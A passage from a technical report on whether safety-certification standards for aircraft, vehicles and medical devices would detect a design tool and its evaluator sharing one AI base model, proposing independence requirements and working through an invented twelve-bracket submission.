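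- *Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation runs the checking. It chooses what to examine and how, and it can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- *Financial independence* means that a separate organisation controls the budget, so the developers can't divert the money.

The annex describes five arrangements. "Classical" independence is rigorous on all three parameters, and regulations generally require it where an error could kill someone. "Embedded" checkers, at the other end, work side by side with the developers. "Internal" checking falls between these two and is done by the developers' colleagues in the same organization, who may overlook errors because they use "the same assumptions or development environment".

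The passage on shared tools comes closest to the wing problem. Checkers may share a system simulation with the developers if a second one would cost too much. They must then run qualification tests to make sure that the shared tool has no errors that could hide errors in the software under test. For the wing, this would mean testing the base model itself, for example against solver runs on panels with small holes.

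However, the annex exempts off-the-shelf tools with an extensive history of use, and its main concern for those tools is checking the input data. A supplier's stress model with hundreds of satisfied customers could qualify for this exemption. But if those customers mostly analysed ordinary panels, their experience is weak evidence about the panels an optimiser would choose. Checking the inputs would not help either, because the base model gives the wrong stress for a correctly described hole.

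Another annex covers software that a developer reuses from an earlier project. One way to check it is to build a separate model of what the software should do and compare its results with the software's. IEEE warns that errors in the model can mask similar errors in the software, but expects two independent sources to produce similar errors only rarely. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives good reason to doubt that such errors are rare, even when the two sides share no components. The annex also warns about "inheritance of errors" when engineers compare new software with the system it replaces. A new surrogate can inherit errors in the same way when its maker validates it against an old one.

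### A second person to review the work

ISO 26262 is the main functional-safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its 2018 edition grades the independence of the people who review safety work:

| Level | Is the review required? | Who must carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | No, only recommended | Someone other than the person who did the work, if the review takes place |
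| I1 | Yes | Someone other than the person who did the work |
| I2 | Yes | Someone outside the team, who reports to a different direct superior |
| I3 | Yes | Someone from a department with separate management, resources and authority over release |

The required level of independence depends on the kind of review and on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. The final safety assessment of an ASIL D system, such as one that could brake a car hard without warning, requires I3. At ASIL C, I2 is enough.

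DO-178C (2011) covers software on board aircraft. It sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and the applicant must meet 30 of them with independence. For the least critical software it regulates, it sets 26 objectives, 2 of which require independence. Independence in verification means that someone other than the developer of an item verifies it. A tool may take that person's place if it does an equivalent job.

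These rules assume that a second person will notice some of what the first one missed. That is usually reasonable because two engineers have different training and habits, but it is less so when both depend on the same model. The wing's two teams could work in different departments, report to different directors and meet level I3, and D and E could still miss the same stress peak. A reviewer would find the shared base model only by asking where each surrogate came from.

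AI agents make the difficulty worse. An agent that writes a simulation set-up and another that reviews it may run on the same language model, as they did in the multi-agent design study described earlier. An applicant should not count the reviewing agent as an independent verifier merely because the two agents have different names and instructions.

### Assessors and auditors from outside the company

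Under the UN rules for automated driving, either a type-approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation or a designated assessor reviews it under the Global Technical Regulation (GTR), depending on the country, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft GTR also required periodic independent audits, both internal and external, of the manufacturer's safety management, according to Sidley. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the GTR alone does not guarantee that an outsider will approve a car before it goes on sale.

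The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles is more specific. As first adopted, it requires manufacturers to show that they carry out independent internal audits of their safety processes, for example every two years, and ensure that suppliers do the same. A certificate for the safety management system lasts at most three years. Assessors must be competent in functional safety and in hazards that arise without any malfunction, and they must understand the links to cybersecurity. The competence clause does not mention machine learning or simulation, so an assessor could meet it without knowing what a base model is.

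The same regulation's testing rules give stronger protection. An authority may not approve a vehicle on simulation alone, and simulation may not replace the physical tests listed in the regulation. The authority must conduct or witness those tests itself. It also chooses the combinations of speed, target and road layout, and can request further scenarios within the system's operating conditions.

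An audit of the company's processes would probably not reveal an error that the driving system and the simulator share, such as the underestimate of swerving cyclists imagined earlier. A track test could reveal it, even if the assessor did not know that the two share components. The regulation's model assessment report has an entry for the manufacturer's methods and tools and their credibility, which would be a natural place to record shared components and the tests chosen because of them.

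Other rules keep assessors from judging their own advice. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, bars auditors from examining a vehicle firm's quality system if they advised the firm on it in the previous three years. Annex VII of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body to be independent of the manufacturer. The body may not design or supply the devices it assesses, or offer consultancy that could compromise its impartiality.

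These safeguards address conflicts of interest but don't make the assessor's technical evidence independent. For instance, an impartial notified body could still check an implant with the same scans the maker used to design it. A driving assessor could run confirmatory tests on the manufacturer's own simulator, since such tests may be virtual.

The UN forum has not settled what qualifications authorities and technical services need to judge virtual tests. GlobalAutoRegs listed this among the outstanding issues after a workshop on using virtual tests in place of physical ones.

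### Two questions about a tool

Rules on tools address the shared surrogate more directly than rules on people. Tool qualification means ensuring that the risk of a tool error affecting safety is acceptably low. Embedded Computing Design's *Beyond TÜV* explains that this risk can be low because the tool makes few errors or because its function does not affect safety. It adds that most standards describe a qualification process but few give details for the most critical applications.

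ISO 26262 starts with the tool's impact. Could a fault in the tool introduce an error into the product, or fail to detect one? If so, the next question is how likely it is that something else would prevent or detect the error. The answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | High confidence that something else would catch it | Medium confidence | Low or unknown |
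|---|---|---|---|
| No | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Yes | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At the other levels, the maker can qualify the tool by validating it, assessing how its supplier developed it, pointing to a record of successful use, or showing that the supplier followed a safety standard. A maker can also avoid qualification by adding a check that catches the tool's errors.

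The engine bracket is not an electronic system, but the same questions work for it. One surrogate guides the optimiser and also produces the stresses for compliance. Suppose two engineers each assess one of its uses:

1. The first engineer considers the surrogate as a design tool. It could lead the optimiser to a thin, weak corner, but the compliance analysis should catch that. The engineer assigns TCL1.
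2. The second engineer considers it as an evidence tool. It could miss a weak corner, but the design process should already have rejected weak shapes. This engineer also assigns TCL1.

Each engineer has relied on the surrogate's other use to catch the error, so nobody qualifies the surrogate. If one person assessed both uses together, they would find no remaining safeguard against the error, and the result would be TCL3. The form has to specify the actual check, and the assessor has to trace what that check depends on.

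The confidence should also be based on how well the evaluator catches faults in the design tool's own output. In the seeding example, the evaluator caught most of the faults that an engineer had prepared but missed more than half of those in the tool's output. An assessor who saw only the first result might accept medium confidence, which the second result would not support.

### Why checking tools face lighter requirements

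For aircraft software, DO-178C determines when a tool needs qualification, and its companion DO-330 (2011) sets out how to qualify it. The applicant must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. For software in the most critical category they are:

| What the tool does | Level |
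|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so it could introduce an error | TQL-1 |
| It could fail to detect an error, and its results also justify cutting some other check or development step | TQL-4 |
| It could only fail to detect an error | TQL-5 |

The lighter requirements for checking tools make sense because these tools cannot put a fault into the product. They do harm only when they miss a mistake made elsewhere, which is rare if the mistakes and the misses are unrelated.

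Using the same surrogate in the design tool and the simulator therefore weakens the case for the lighter level. The same weights can cause an error and then miss it, so the maker cannot treat the two failures as independent. By analogy, such a surrogate should meet at least the standard for a tool that can introduce errors. The middle row of the table is also relevant, because a maker who uses a surrogate to avoid a rig test is using one check to justify cutting another.

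DO-330's supporting material also covers using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one, and includes common causes of error as something to consider. A careful applicant who applied this to the wing would have to ask whether D and E had a common origin. Few other tool rules lead directly to that question. But the material would apply only if the applicant or the authority had agreed to use DO-330 for the wing's surrogates.

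### Where engineering simulation falls outside

DO-178C applies to airborne software. A finite-element code that computes stress in a wing does not produce such software, so DO-178C does not require anyone to qualify it. EASA checks the results of structural analysis but does not approve the tools. Its 2026 paper on AI-based tools proposes extending qualification to some surrogates.

The scope of ISO 26262 similarly leaves out a tailgate or a bracket, but it includes an automated driving system because that system is electronic. If a carmaker verifies the driving system with a traffic simulator, and the safety activities under ISO 26262 rely on that simulator, the tool questions apply equally to the simulator's learned pedestrians and the code around them.

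Britain's military rule is unusual because it covers models of both kinds. *Digital Models and Simulations Supporting Airworthiness-Related Decision-Making* sends software-related models to DO-330. Its annex explains that a model used to support software development would most likely follow that route. For other models, Issue 2 lists ten things that a suitable standard should cover, including:

- verification, validation and pedigree of the data and inputs
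- uncertainty and sensitivity to changes in the inputs
- competence of the people involved
- management of changes

The wing's surrogates would come under this second route. Separation between the design tool and the simulation is not one of the ten items. Data pedigree could still reveal the base model if the applicant traces it for both D and E. But the rule concerns models that support airworthiness decisions, and an applicant might argue that D only helped choose a layout.

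The rule also gives the Military Aviation Authority a chance to find the overlap early. The applicant must agree its approach to each model, or group of similar models, with the authority, a step the rule describes as an independent review. An assessor could ask for a dependency table at that stage, before the applicant has spent money on evidence.

The credibility assessments for road-vehicle simulation and the FDA's guidance for devices require or recommend evidence that a simulation is good enough for its use. A thorough review of that evidence may reveal a component shared by the design tool and the evaluator, but that is different from requiring the two to be independent.

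### Common causes in the product

Engineers have separate methods for failures that defeat two safeguards at once. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps and can land safely with either. If each fails on 1 flight in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 flight in 10 billion. If 1 percent of the failures have a cause that disables both pumps, the rate rises a thousandfold, to about 1 in 10 million.

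Aircraft makers look for such causes in a *common-mode analysis*, one of the methods in SAE International's ARP4761A (2023), which EUROCAE publishes as ED-135. The analyst goes through every place where the safety assessment multiplies the probabilities of failures on the assumption that they are independent, and looks for anything that could undermine that assumption, such as identical software, parts from one faulty batch or the same maintenance error on both sides. The maker then removes the common cause or justifies accepting it.

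IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, deals with the same problem in industry. An annex to its 2010 edition helps engineers estimate the common-cause fraction *β* by scoring a pair of hardware channels on a list of questions. One question is whether different designers worked on the two channels without communicating. Depending on the score and the type of equipment, *β* is between 0.5 and 10 percent. A maker should not use these values for two surrogates, because the scoring reflects experience with hardware and a base model shared by both surrogates could make *β* much larger.

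The equivalent in ISO 26262 is dependent failure analysis. The 2018 edition lists using the same software tools as one example of what can couple two elements. For example, if the same compiler produced the programs in both of a car's braking controllers, a compiler fault could disable both.

These methods can therefore identify a design tool as a source of failure, but they do so by examining the product. Suppose two brackets hold an engine, each strong enough to hold it alone, and engineers used the same surrogate model to design both. An analyst could list the surrogate as a common cause of failure, because an error in it could weaken both brackets. Structural rules normally govern the strength of such parts, so the analyst might not be asked to check for this, but the same reasoning would apply.

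A single bracket gives the product's safety assessment nothing to compare. The design tool and the evaluator are not parts of the aircraft, so neither appears in its fault tree. The assessment takes the bracket's strength from the compliance report as fact. If the surrogate behind that report shares an error with the surrogate that shaped the bracket, the common-mode analysis would start from the wrong strength and have no step that could correct it.

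### Separate training and test data

Rules for AI add another kind of separation, between sets of data. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence the FAA and the industry might want for neural networks on board aircraft. It distinguishes the training data engineers use to build a model, the validation data they use to tune it and the test data they use to evaluate the finished model.

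In machine learning, developers use "validation data" to help adjust the model, so agreement with those data is closer to calibration than to validation as EASA and the FDA use the term for simulation. If a compliance report offers "validation accuracy" as proof of validity, the figure may measure how well the maker tuned its surrogate. An assessor should ask whether the figure came from test data, and whether those data were solver results or measurements.

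Agogino and colleagues also want evidence that the data are representative, relevant, complete and accurate, but they leave open how much evidence is sufficient for a given level of risk. Their work covers fixed networks trained on labelled examples, and many surrogates fit that description. However, it addresses networks used in flight, not those used only to supply evidence.

The formal AI standards have a similar focus. SAE International and EUROCAE have jointly worked on a process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft products that contain AI. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers safety-related electronic systems that use AI. It treats training, validation and test data as separate sets and has a chapter on confidence in the tools used to develop the AI. Its scope includes a learned driving system but not a steel bracket designed by a learned tool.

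Even where such a standard applies, the requirement to separate training data from test data covers each model individually. Suppose a company has 10,000 solver runs. The design team trains its surrogate on the first 5,000 and tests it on the rest, while the evidence team does the reverse. Both teams have kept their training and test data separate, but all the runs came from one solver, and each surrogate was trained on the other's test data. If both teams also started from a base model trained on all 10,000 runs, neither surrogate was tested on unseen cases.

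A rule that separates the two models' data does not also require the models to have different origins. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the AI management system proposed in the UN forum would add organisational processes for data and model development to the existing safety processes. These processes could include keeping the records an assessor needs to trace a model's ancestry, but whether a company may derive both models from the same ancestor is a separate decision.

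### Whether each rule would find one base model

The answers below apply to the wing, whose design and evidence both depend on the same base model. Where a rule does not formally cover a wing, the answer is for a maker that follows the rule voluntarily.

| Rule | What it separates | Would it detect the shared base model? |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1012 (current edition 2024; answer based on the 2004 annex) | People, management, money and tools | Probably, if the checkers use their own tools or test the shared one. The exemption for established tools could let it through |
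| ISO 26262 review levels (2018) | People and departments | Only if a reviewer asks where both surrogates came from |
| DO-178C independence (2011) | The developer and the verifier | Only if the verifier asks the same question |
| Audits and assessors for automated driving (EU 2022, UN 2026) | The manufacturer and those who check it | Not by independence alone. A well-chosen physical test could expose the error without revealing its source |
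| Notified bodies under the EU Medical Device Regulation (2017) | The manufacturer and the assessor | Not by independence alone |
| ISO 26262 tool confidence (2018) | A tool's errors and the check that should catch them | Yes, if one person assesses both uses and traces the check. Separate assessments could miss it |
| DO-330 (2011) | A tool's errors and the check that should catch them | Possibly, if the applicant considers errors common to both tools |
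| British military rule RA 5812 (Issue 3, 2025; answer based on Issue 2) | No separation of tools; it requires credible models and an independent review | Possibly, through data pedigree, if the applicant also traces the design tool |
| Common-mode analysis in ARP4761A (2023) | Causes of failure in the aircraft | Only if the base model shaped two parts that back each other up |
| Common-cause analysis in IEC 61508 (2010) | Causes of failure in a safety system | Only in the same circumstances |
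| Separate training and test data, as in ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Data within one model's development | No, because two models can each meet the rule and have the same origin |

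## Setting independence requirements for shared models

A maker can follow today's independence standards and still build its design tool and its evaluator from the same base model. An authority that wants to prevent this has to add its own requirement, and an applicant can offer one in its proposed means of compliance.

In software security, related AI models now write code, defend it and search it for flaws. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that developers should measure independence on each pair of models instead of inferring it from an organisation chart. The measure is the evaluator's miss rate on the design tool's own faults divided by its miss rate on faults from other sources. A ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently. In the seeding example, the evaluator missed 55 percent of the tool's own faults and 15 percent of the engineer's, a ratio of 3.7.

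The article reports no experiment, and Ghanem warns that physical systems, where harm is often irreversible, would need a separate treatment of consequences. No published source appears to give a procedure for aircraft parts, vehicles or implants. The steps below are therefore an inference:

1. Write down the claim and what could happen if it is wrong.
2. Trace the shared components and name an error that each could carry.
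3. For each error, choose a reference evaluation that could expose it.
4. Before anyone sees a result, fix the number of tests, the limits for agreement and who chooses the test points.
5. Agree what the applicant must do if a test fails, and which later changes cancel a good result.

### What each degree of separation can expose

The choice in step 3 depends on how much the check shares with the design tool. The ranking below is also an inference, and runs from least to most separate.

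| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors that survive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with different weights, same training data | Bad luck in one training run | Gaps and errors in the data | Hours of training |
| Surrogate with different training data, same solver | Gaps in one dataset | Gaps in both datasets, and solver errors | Hundreds of new solver runs |
| The original solver, run on the final design | The surrogate's errors on that design | Wrong joints, loads or mesh settings | One run per design and load case |
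| A different solver, set up by other people | Numerical errors and simplifications in the first solver | Loads, material data and requirements that both use | A second model and staff who know it |
| A physical test | Any error that shows up in the tested condition | Errors in other conditions, or in the load the rig applies | A finished part, a rig and weeks or months of work |

Generating new training data can take a lot of computing time. *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* reports 96 processor-core hours per design. At that rate, 500 new runs would take 48,000 core hours.

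Even changing only a model's weights can reveal how much a simulation's result depends on them. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes two versions of a network trained from the same seed, on the same data and with the same recipe. Their training runs diverged in a way that could not be reproduced, so they ended up with different weights. When each version ran inside a larger simulation, one lasted 56 steps and the other 397.

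But agreement between such models is weak evidence. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on designing stellarators (fusion devices that hold hot plasma in twisted magnetic fields), had different surrogates rank the same pool of designs and found that the quality of the best design held up. It notes that this did not retrain the design tools or test the whole process. Averaging four surrogates also raised the accuracy of predicting whether a design was feasible from 96.8 to 97.6 percent. That accuracy was measured against a solver's answers, so the gain is no evidence that the solver is right.

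Splitting one dataset between two models may do little to make their errors independent. Gorbett and colleagues first trained both probes in each pair on the same examples, then retrained them on separate halves. The correlation between errors fell by 0.04 for one kind of probe and did not fall for the other, and the rate of joint errors did not change for either. With half the data, the error rate of the better probe in each pair rose from 18.6 to 21.0 percent for the first kind. Both halves came from the same collections and had the same gaps, so a maker that wants separate training data to count toward independence needs data from another source.

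*Janus* (2026) gives an example, with a fluorescent protein, of measurements contradicting a surrogate's predictions over a whole search. As the search moved away from the surrogate's training data, the predicted scores of the selected proteins rose to about 5.6 while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

A check lower in the table is not always better. The rig test in the wing example took its loads from the same air-load model as the design, so a second air-load model could have exposed an error in those loads that the rig test could not. A different solver also loses much of its value as a check if the same AI agent sets up both solvers.

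### Five requirements that an assessor can check

The following draft combines published proposals with inferences:

1. *Origins.* The applicant declares the origin of every model, dataset, solver and AI agent behind the design and behind the evidence, with a version and a file hash for each. The assessor treats any undisclosed origin as shared.
2. *Separate evaluations.* Agreement with a reference evaluation counts as validation only if nobody used that evaluation to train or tune the design tool or the evaluator.
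3. *Locked predictions.* The applicant freezes its models and files its predictions with the assessor at least two weeks before the tests.
4. *Chosen tests.* After receiving the predictions, the assessor chooses at least half of the test points. They include champions, designs on which two evaluators disagree, and designs picked at random.
5. *Repeated checks.* After any change to the weights, the solver, the optimiser or the range of designs, the applicant repeats the checks before offering new results as evidence.

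*SCAFFOLD* (2026), which concerns reusable skills for AI agents, proposes disclosing the evaluator's identity, its source data and the origin of the reference answers. It treats independence as a hypothesis to test even when the origins differ. Ghanem would also look for shared prompts and agent software, and ask what each check compares against. A second solver that takes its loads from the same wrong requirement will repeat the error. Treating undisclosed origins as shared is an inference, and it gives the applicant a reason to require disclosure in its supplier contracts.

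Ma and Zhao require certified conclusions to rest on reference evaluations, but they let a maker train on those evaluations too. The draft is stricter and requires separate evaluations for validation. This extension of their rule is an inference. The draft still lets a maker use a test of the finished bracket as direct evidence about that bracket, even if the result later becomes training data.

Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025) already requires locked predictions for consumer ratings. A carmaker must submit its simulated results at least two weeks before the sled tests, which put a dummy, a seat and restraints through the deceleration of a crash. Euro NCAP then issues a reference number that must be attached to the sled and visible in every video. The carmaker may not modify its vehicle model during the procedure.

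If the simulation and the test disagree too much, the carmaker must show that the test conditions caused the difference. It may then adjust only the dummy's position, the initial shape of the seat, the belt positions and the crash pulse, so it can't soften the seat foam to make the simulation match the test.

The protocol's limits would be too loose for most certification decisions. For injury measures, it allows simulation and test results to differ by just under 30 percent of the performance limit. A model that predicts 75 percent of the limit would still meet that criterion if the test gave 104 percent. An authority should therefore require a predicted safety margin larger than the disagreement it accepts.

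Under *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), Euro NCAP chooses its spot tests after it receives the predictions. If fewer than 75 percent of the spot tests in a group of scenarios meet the criteria, Euro NCAP refuses the simulation dossier for that group. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) sets three to five random tests for each scenario in the standard range.

Random tests alone easily miss rare errors. If a tenth of the predictions for a scenario are wrong, three random tests will miss all the errors 73 percent of the time. Champions are worth adding because the search may have found them by exploiting the evaluator's errors, as Ma and Zhao's audits assume. By inference, designs on which two evaluators disagree are also worth testing, since at least one evaluator must be wrong about each and a test is likely to be informative. The random tests remain necessary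 because two evaluators with the same error will agree. Ghanem adds that developers could tune a model to known test cases, so the assessor should keep its list confidential and change it periodically.

Ma and Zhao cancel an audit result after retraining, and Ghanem would measure the failure ratio again after any change of model, supplier or fine-tuning. Repeating the same recipe is not enough, as the two network versions that lasted 56 and 397 steps show. The draft's repeated checks also cover the optimiser because, in the protein example, the surrogate stayed frozen and the search alone took it into a region where it was wrong.

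An assessor can apply most of these requirements without inspecting the model's internals. Ma and Zhao make the same point about their audits, which need no assumptions about a surrogate's structure or training and so suit models from outside suppliers.

### Matching the demands to the consequence

Applying every independence requirement to a low-risk part such as a cup holder would waste money. The British military matrix in *Digital Models and Simulations Supporting Airworthiness-Related Decision-Making* provides a scale for adjusting them. The requirements below are inferences and are not part of that matrix.

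| Level | Minimum separation for each shared component that could hide a dangerous error | Other demands |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | Declared origins |
| C | The original solver, run on every submitted design | Declared origins, separate evaluations and repeated checks |
| B | A different solver or a physical test | All five requirements |
| A | A physical test, or a different solver with a larger safety margin where no test is possible | All five requirements, and a written reason for every overlap left untested |

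As with tool confidence levels, the assessor should set one level for the surrogate's combined use in design and evidence.

A maker that wants to use a surrogate to choose many future designs also needs a champion audit, with a failure limit of perhaps 5 percent at Level B and 1 percent at Level A.

As in the earlier rig-test example, the maker can also lower the level by testing every finished part and relying less on the model.

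### Four practical objections

Independent data may not exist. An implant maker might own the only large set of suitable scans, and nobody has many recordings of children stepping out from behind vans. A maker can still set aside all the data from certain hospitals or cities before development begins. It can also collect a small amount of new data to check for the errors on its list, such as measurements of a few cadaver bones.

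New measurements improve a surrogate more efficiently when the maker takes them on the candidates the surrogate rates highest. In synthetic tests, Ma and Zhao made a perfect surrogate overrate some candidates, then corrected its predictions. When they started with the highest-rated candidates, 50 to 530 corrections restored it to an acceptable standard, while 6,400 random corrections did not. The maker would still need other measurements to check the repaired surrogate. If no independent evidence is available, the missing test would count as uncertainty under *SCAFFOLD*. For a certification claim, that could mean approving the part for a narrower range of use or making it heavier.

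A second model may be weaker than the first. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two copies of one language model both failed on 90 percent of the tasks that at least one of them failed. A different model shared fewer failures with the first, but it was also weaker, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a weaker one. Using a different model from another supplier had no clear additional benefit.

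Ghanem's ratio can mislead here too. An evaluator that misses 4 percent of the tool's own faults and 1 percent of others has a ratio of 4. One that misses 30 percent of both has a ratio of 1 but is a far worse check. A requirement should therefore limit the miss rate on the tool's own faults and use the ratio to help find the cause of those misses.

Redundancy can help even when errors overlap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 programs from the specification that Knight and Leveson used, and ran them on a million inputs. Many of the programs failed together, often where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

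Two models may agree because both are right. Usually they are, since most designs are sound. The question is how much the second model's agreement adds. Suppose 2 percent of designs are faulty, each evaluator passes every sound design, and each misses 5 percent of ordinary faults. The chance that a passed design is faulty is then:

| | After one evaluator passes it | After both pass it |
|---|---|---|
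| The evaluators err independently | 0.10% | 0.005% |
| Both always miss the same half of the faults | 1.06% | 1.01% |

Even in the second row, about 99 percent of the agreements are correct, but the second evaluator adds almost nothing. A maker cannot tell from a high rate of agreement which row describes its own case. Gorbett and colleagues found that the share of false claims among those two language models both accepted ranged from under 3 percent to 37 percent, depending on the dataset.

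Physical tests cover few conditions. Under Euro NCAP's crash protocol, two sled tests support all the simulated load cases. Some tests are also too dangerous for the track, such as those in which a car approaches another travelling faster than 100 km/h. For these, Euro NCAP accepts simulation or the carmaker's own track data. But a carmaker that uses simulation for them must also simulate every other case for which it claims performance in the same scenario. Euro NCAP can then check the simulation with physical tests where testing is safe. An aviation authority could adopt a similar rule, requiring a model that predicts an untestable combination of failures to also predict some combinations that a pilot can test in flight.

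A few tests can be enough to reject a bad evaluator, though they cannot prove that an evaluator is accurate in all conditions. They work best when the assessor chooses conditions in which a known overlap would cause a visible error.

### When one shared evaluator beats an unrelated one

The hardest objection to requiring independence is that one well-tested shared model may be a better check than an unrelated model of lower quality. Sharing seems to have done little harm in *Risk-Aware Generative Inpainting for Optimized Design Editing of EV Battery Cooling Channels* (2026), which used one surrogate to train a design tool for battery coolant channels and to score its edits. When the researchers ran the flow solver on 240 edited designs, its results agreed with the surrogate's in 116 of 120 comparisons on whether the tool had done better than random editing. They also found no sign that the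 tool's advantage came from the surrogate's errors. However, those errors grew more than threefold when predicted pressures went outside the training range, and the researchers did not measure a real battery in these checks.

Whether to prefer the shared evaluator depends on how many faults have a shared cause. Suppose it misses 5 percent of ordinary faults and every fault with a shared cause. An unrelated evaluator misses 20 percent of all faults. If *β* is the fraction with a shared cause, the shared evaluator misses *β* + (1 − *β*) × 0.05 of them. The two are equally good when

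*β* + 0.05(1 − *β*) = 0.20, so *β* = 0.15 / 0.95 ≈ 16 percent.

| Faults with a shared cause | Missed by the shared evaluator | Missed by the unrelated one | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 20% | 2.9% |
| 16% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 20% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 20% | 10.5% |

The shared evaluator is the better single check below 16 percent, so banning it there would let more faults through. Above 16 percent, the unrelated evaluator is better, even though it misses four times as many ordinary faults. The last column assumes that the two evaluators err independently on faults without a shared cause. If so, requiring a design to pass both works better than using either one alone.

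The maker can run the shared evaluator and an unrelated one on the same confirmed faults from its design tool and compare their miss rates, without knowing *β*. The shared evaluator in the seeding example missed 55 percent of such faults, so an unrelated one that missed 20 percent would be much better.

The comparison leaves out false alarms. Suppose the shared evaluator rejects 2 percent of sound designs and the unrelated one rejects 10 percent. Out of 10,000 designs, 9,800 are sound, so the first raises 196 false alarms and the second 980. If their false alarms are independent, requiring designs to pass both evaluators produces 1,156. Resolving all the alarms with solver runs would take about 4, 20 and 23 days, respectively, on Yeh's workstation. Engineers who see that many false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones.

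It also assumes that the unrelated evaluator finds shared-cause faults as easily as other faults. If shared-cause faults are hard for any model to find and the evaluator misses half of them, the break-even point rises to 23 percent. All faults count equally here, so an evaluator that misses a few fatal ones could look better than one that misses many minor ones. The unrelated evaluator stays unrelated only while the optimiser does not use its scores. Once those scores guide the search, the designs will start to exploit the evaluator's errors as well.

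### An invented submission for twelve brackets

A maker submits twelve engine brackets for variants of a transport aircraft. It claims that the peak stress in each stays below 320 MPa in 40 load cases. One surrogate guided the optimiser, and a second supplied the stresses for the compliance report. The maker offers to test one bracket of its own choice. A broken bracket could bring the aircraft down, and the other eleven would be judged by simulation alone, so the assessor sets Level A.

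The declaration of origins shows four overlaps:

| Shared component | Error it could carry | What the assessor demands |
|---|---|---|
| Base model behind both surrogates | Flattens stress in thin corners | The original solver with a finer mesh, on all 12 brackets in all 40 load cases, and strain gauges at the corners in the rig tests |
| Solver behind both sets of training data | Treats the bolted joint as rigid | A second solver that lets the joint slip, and strain gauges beside the bolts in the rig tests |
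| AI agent that listed the load cases for both | Leaves out a severe case | A list that an engineer writes from the certification requirements before seeing the agent's, with rig loads taken from the engineer's list |
| Handbook value for the metal's stiffness | None likely to matter | A written reason for leaving it untested |

Ghanem notes that people who see a machine's answer first tend to adopt its assumptions, so the engineer works without the agent's list. The assessor does not ask for a champion audit because 480 solver runs will check every bracket directly. The runs would take about ten days on Yeh's workstation.

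Two weeks before the rig tests, the maker files the hashes of its models and the solver's predicted stress at each gauge. The assessor then picks three brackets: the one with the largest predicted margin, the one on which the two solvers disagree most, and one at random. Both sides have already agreed that no computed stress may exceed 290 MPa and that each measurement must come within 10 percent of the filed prediction. The highest measured stress that could pass is therefore 319 MPa, just under the limit.

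In the first possible result, the highest computed stress is 286 MPa and every gauge reading is within 7 percent of its prediction. The engineer's list adds one load case, which the solver shows to be mild. The assessor accepts the evidence for all twelve brackets, for the listed loads and the stated metal. If the maker later retrains its surrogates, these brackets are unaffected, but the maker would have to repeat the checks before using the new versions for a thirteenth bracket.

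In the second case, the measurements on two brackets match the predictions equally well, but those on the bracket where the solvers disagreed do not. A gauge beside one of its bolts gives 310 MPa, while the original solver predicted 250. The bracket is still under 320 MPa, yet the assessor refuses the simulation evidence for the whole family. The measured stress is 24 percent above the prediction, and the same error in a bracket with a computed stress of 280 MPa would put the actual stress at about 347 MPa.

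The second solver had predicted 302 MPa at that gauge, within 3 percent of the measurement. The maker may offer that solver's results for all twelve brackets, with newly filed predictions and rig tests on brackets the assessor has not yet used. The bracket that measured 310 MPa will need more metal around the bolt, because 302 MPa is above the agreed 290 MPa. The maker may not raise the original predictions by 24 percent and count the same test as confirmation, because that would be calibration.
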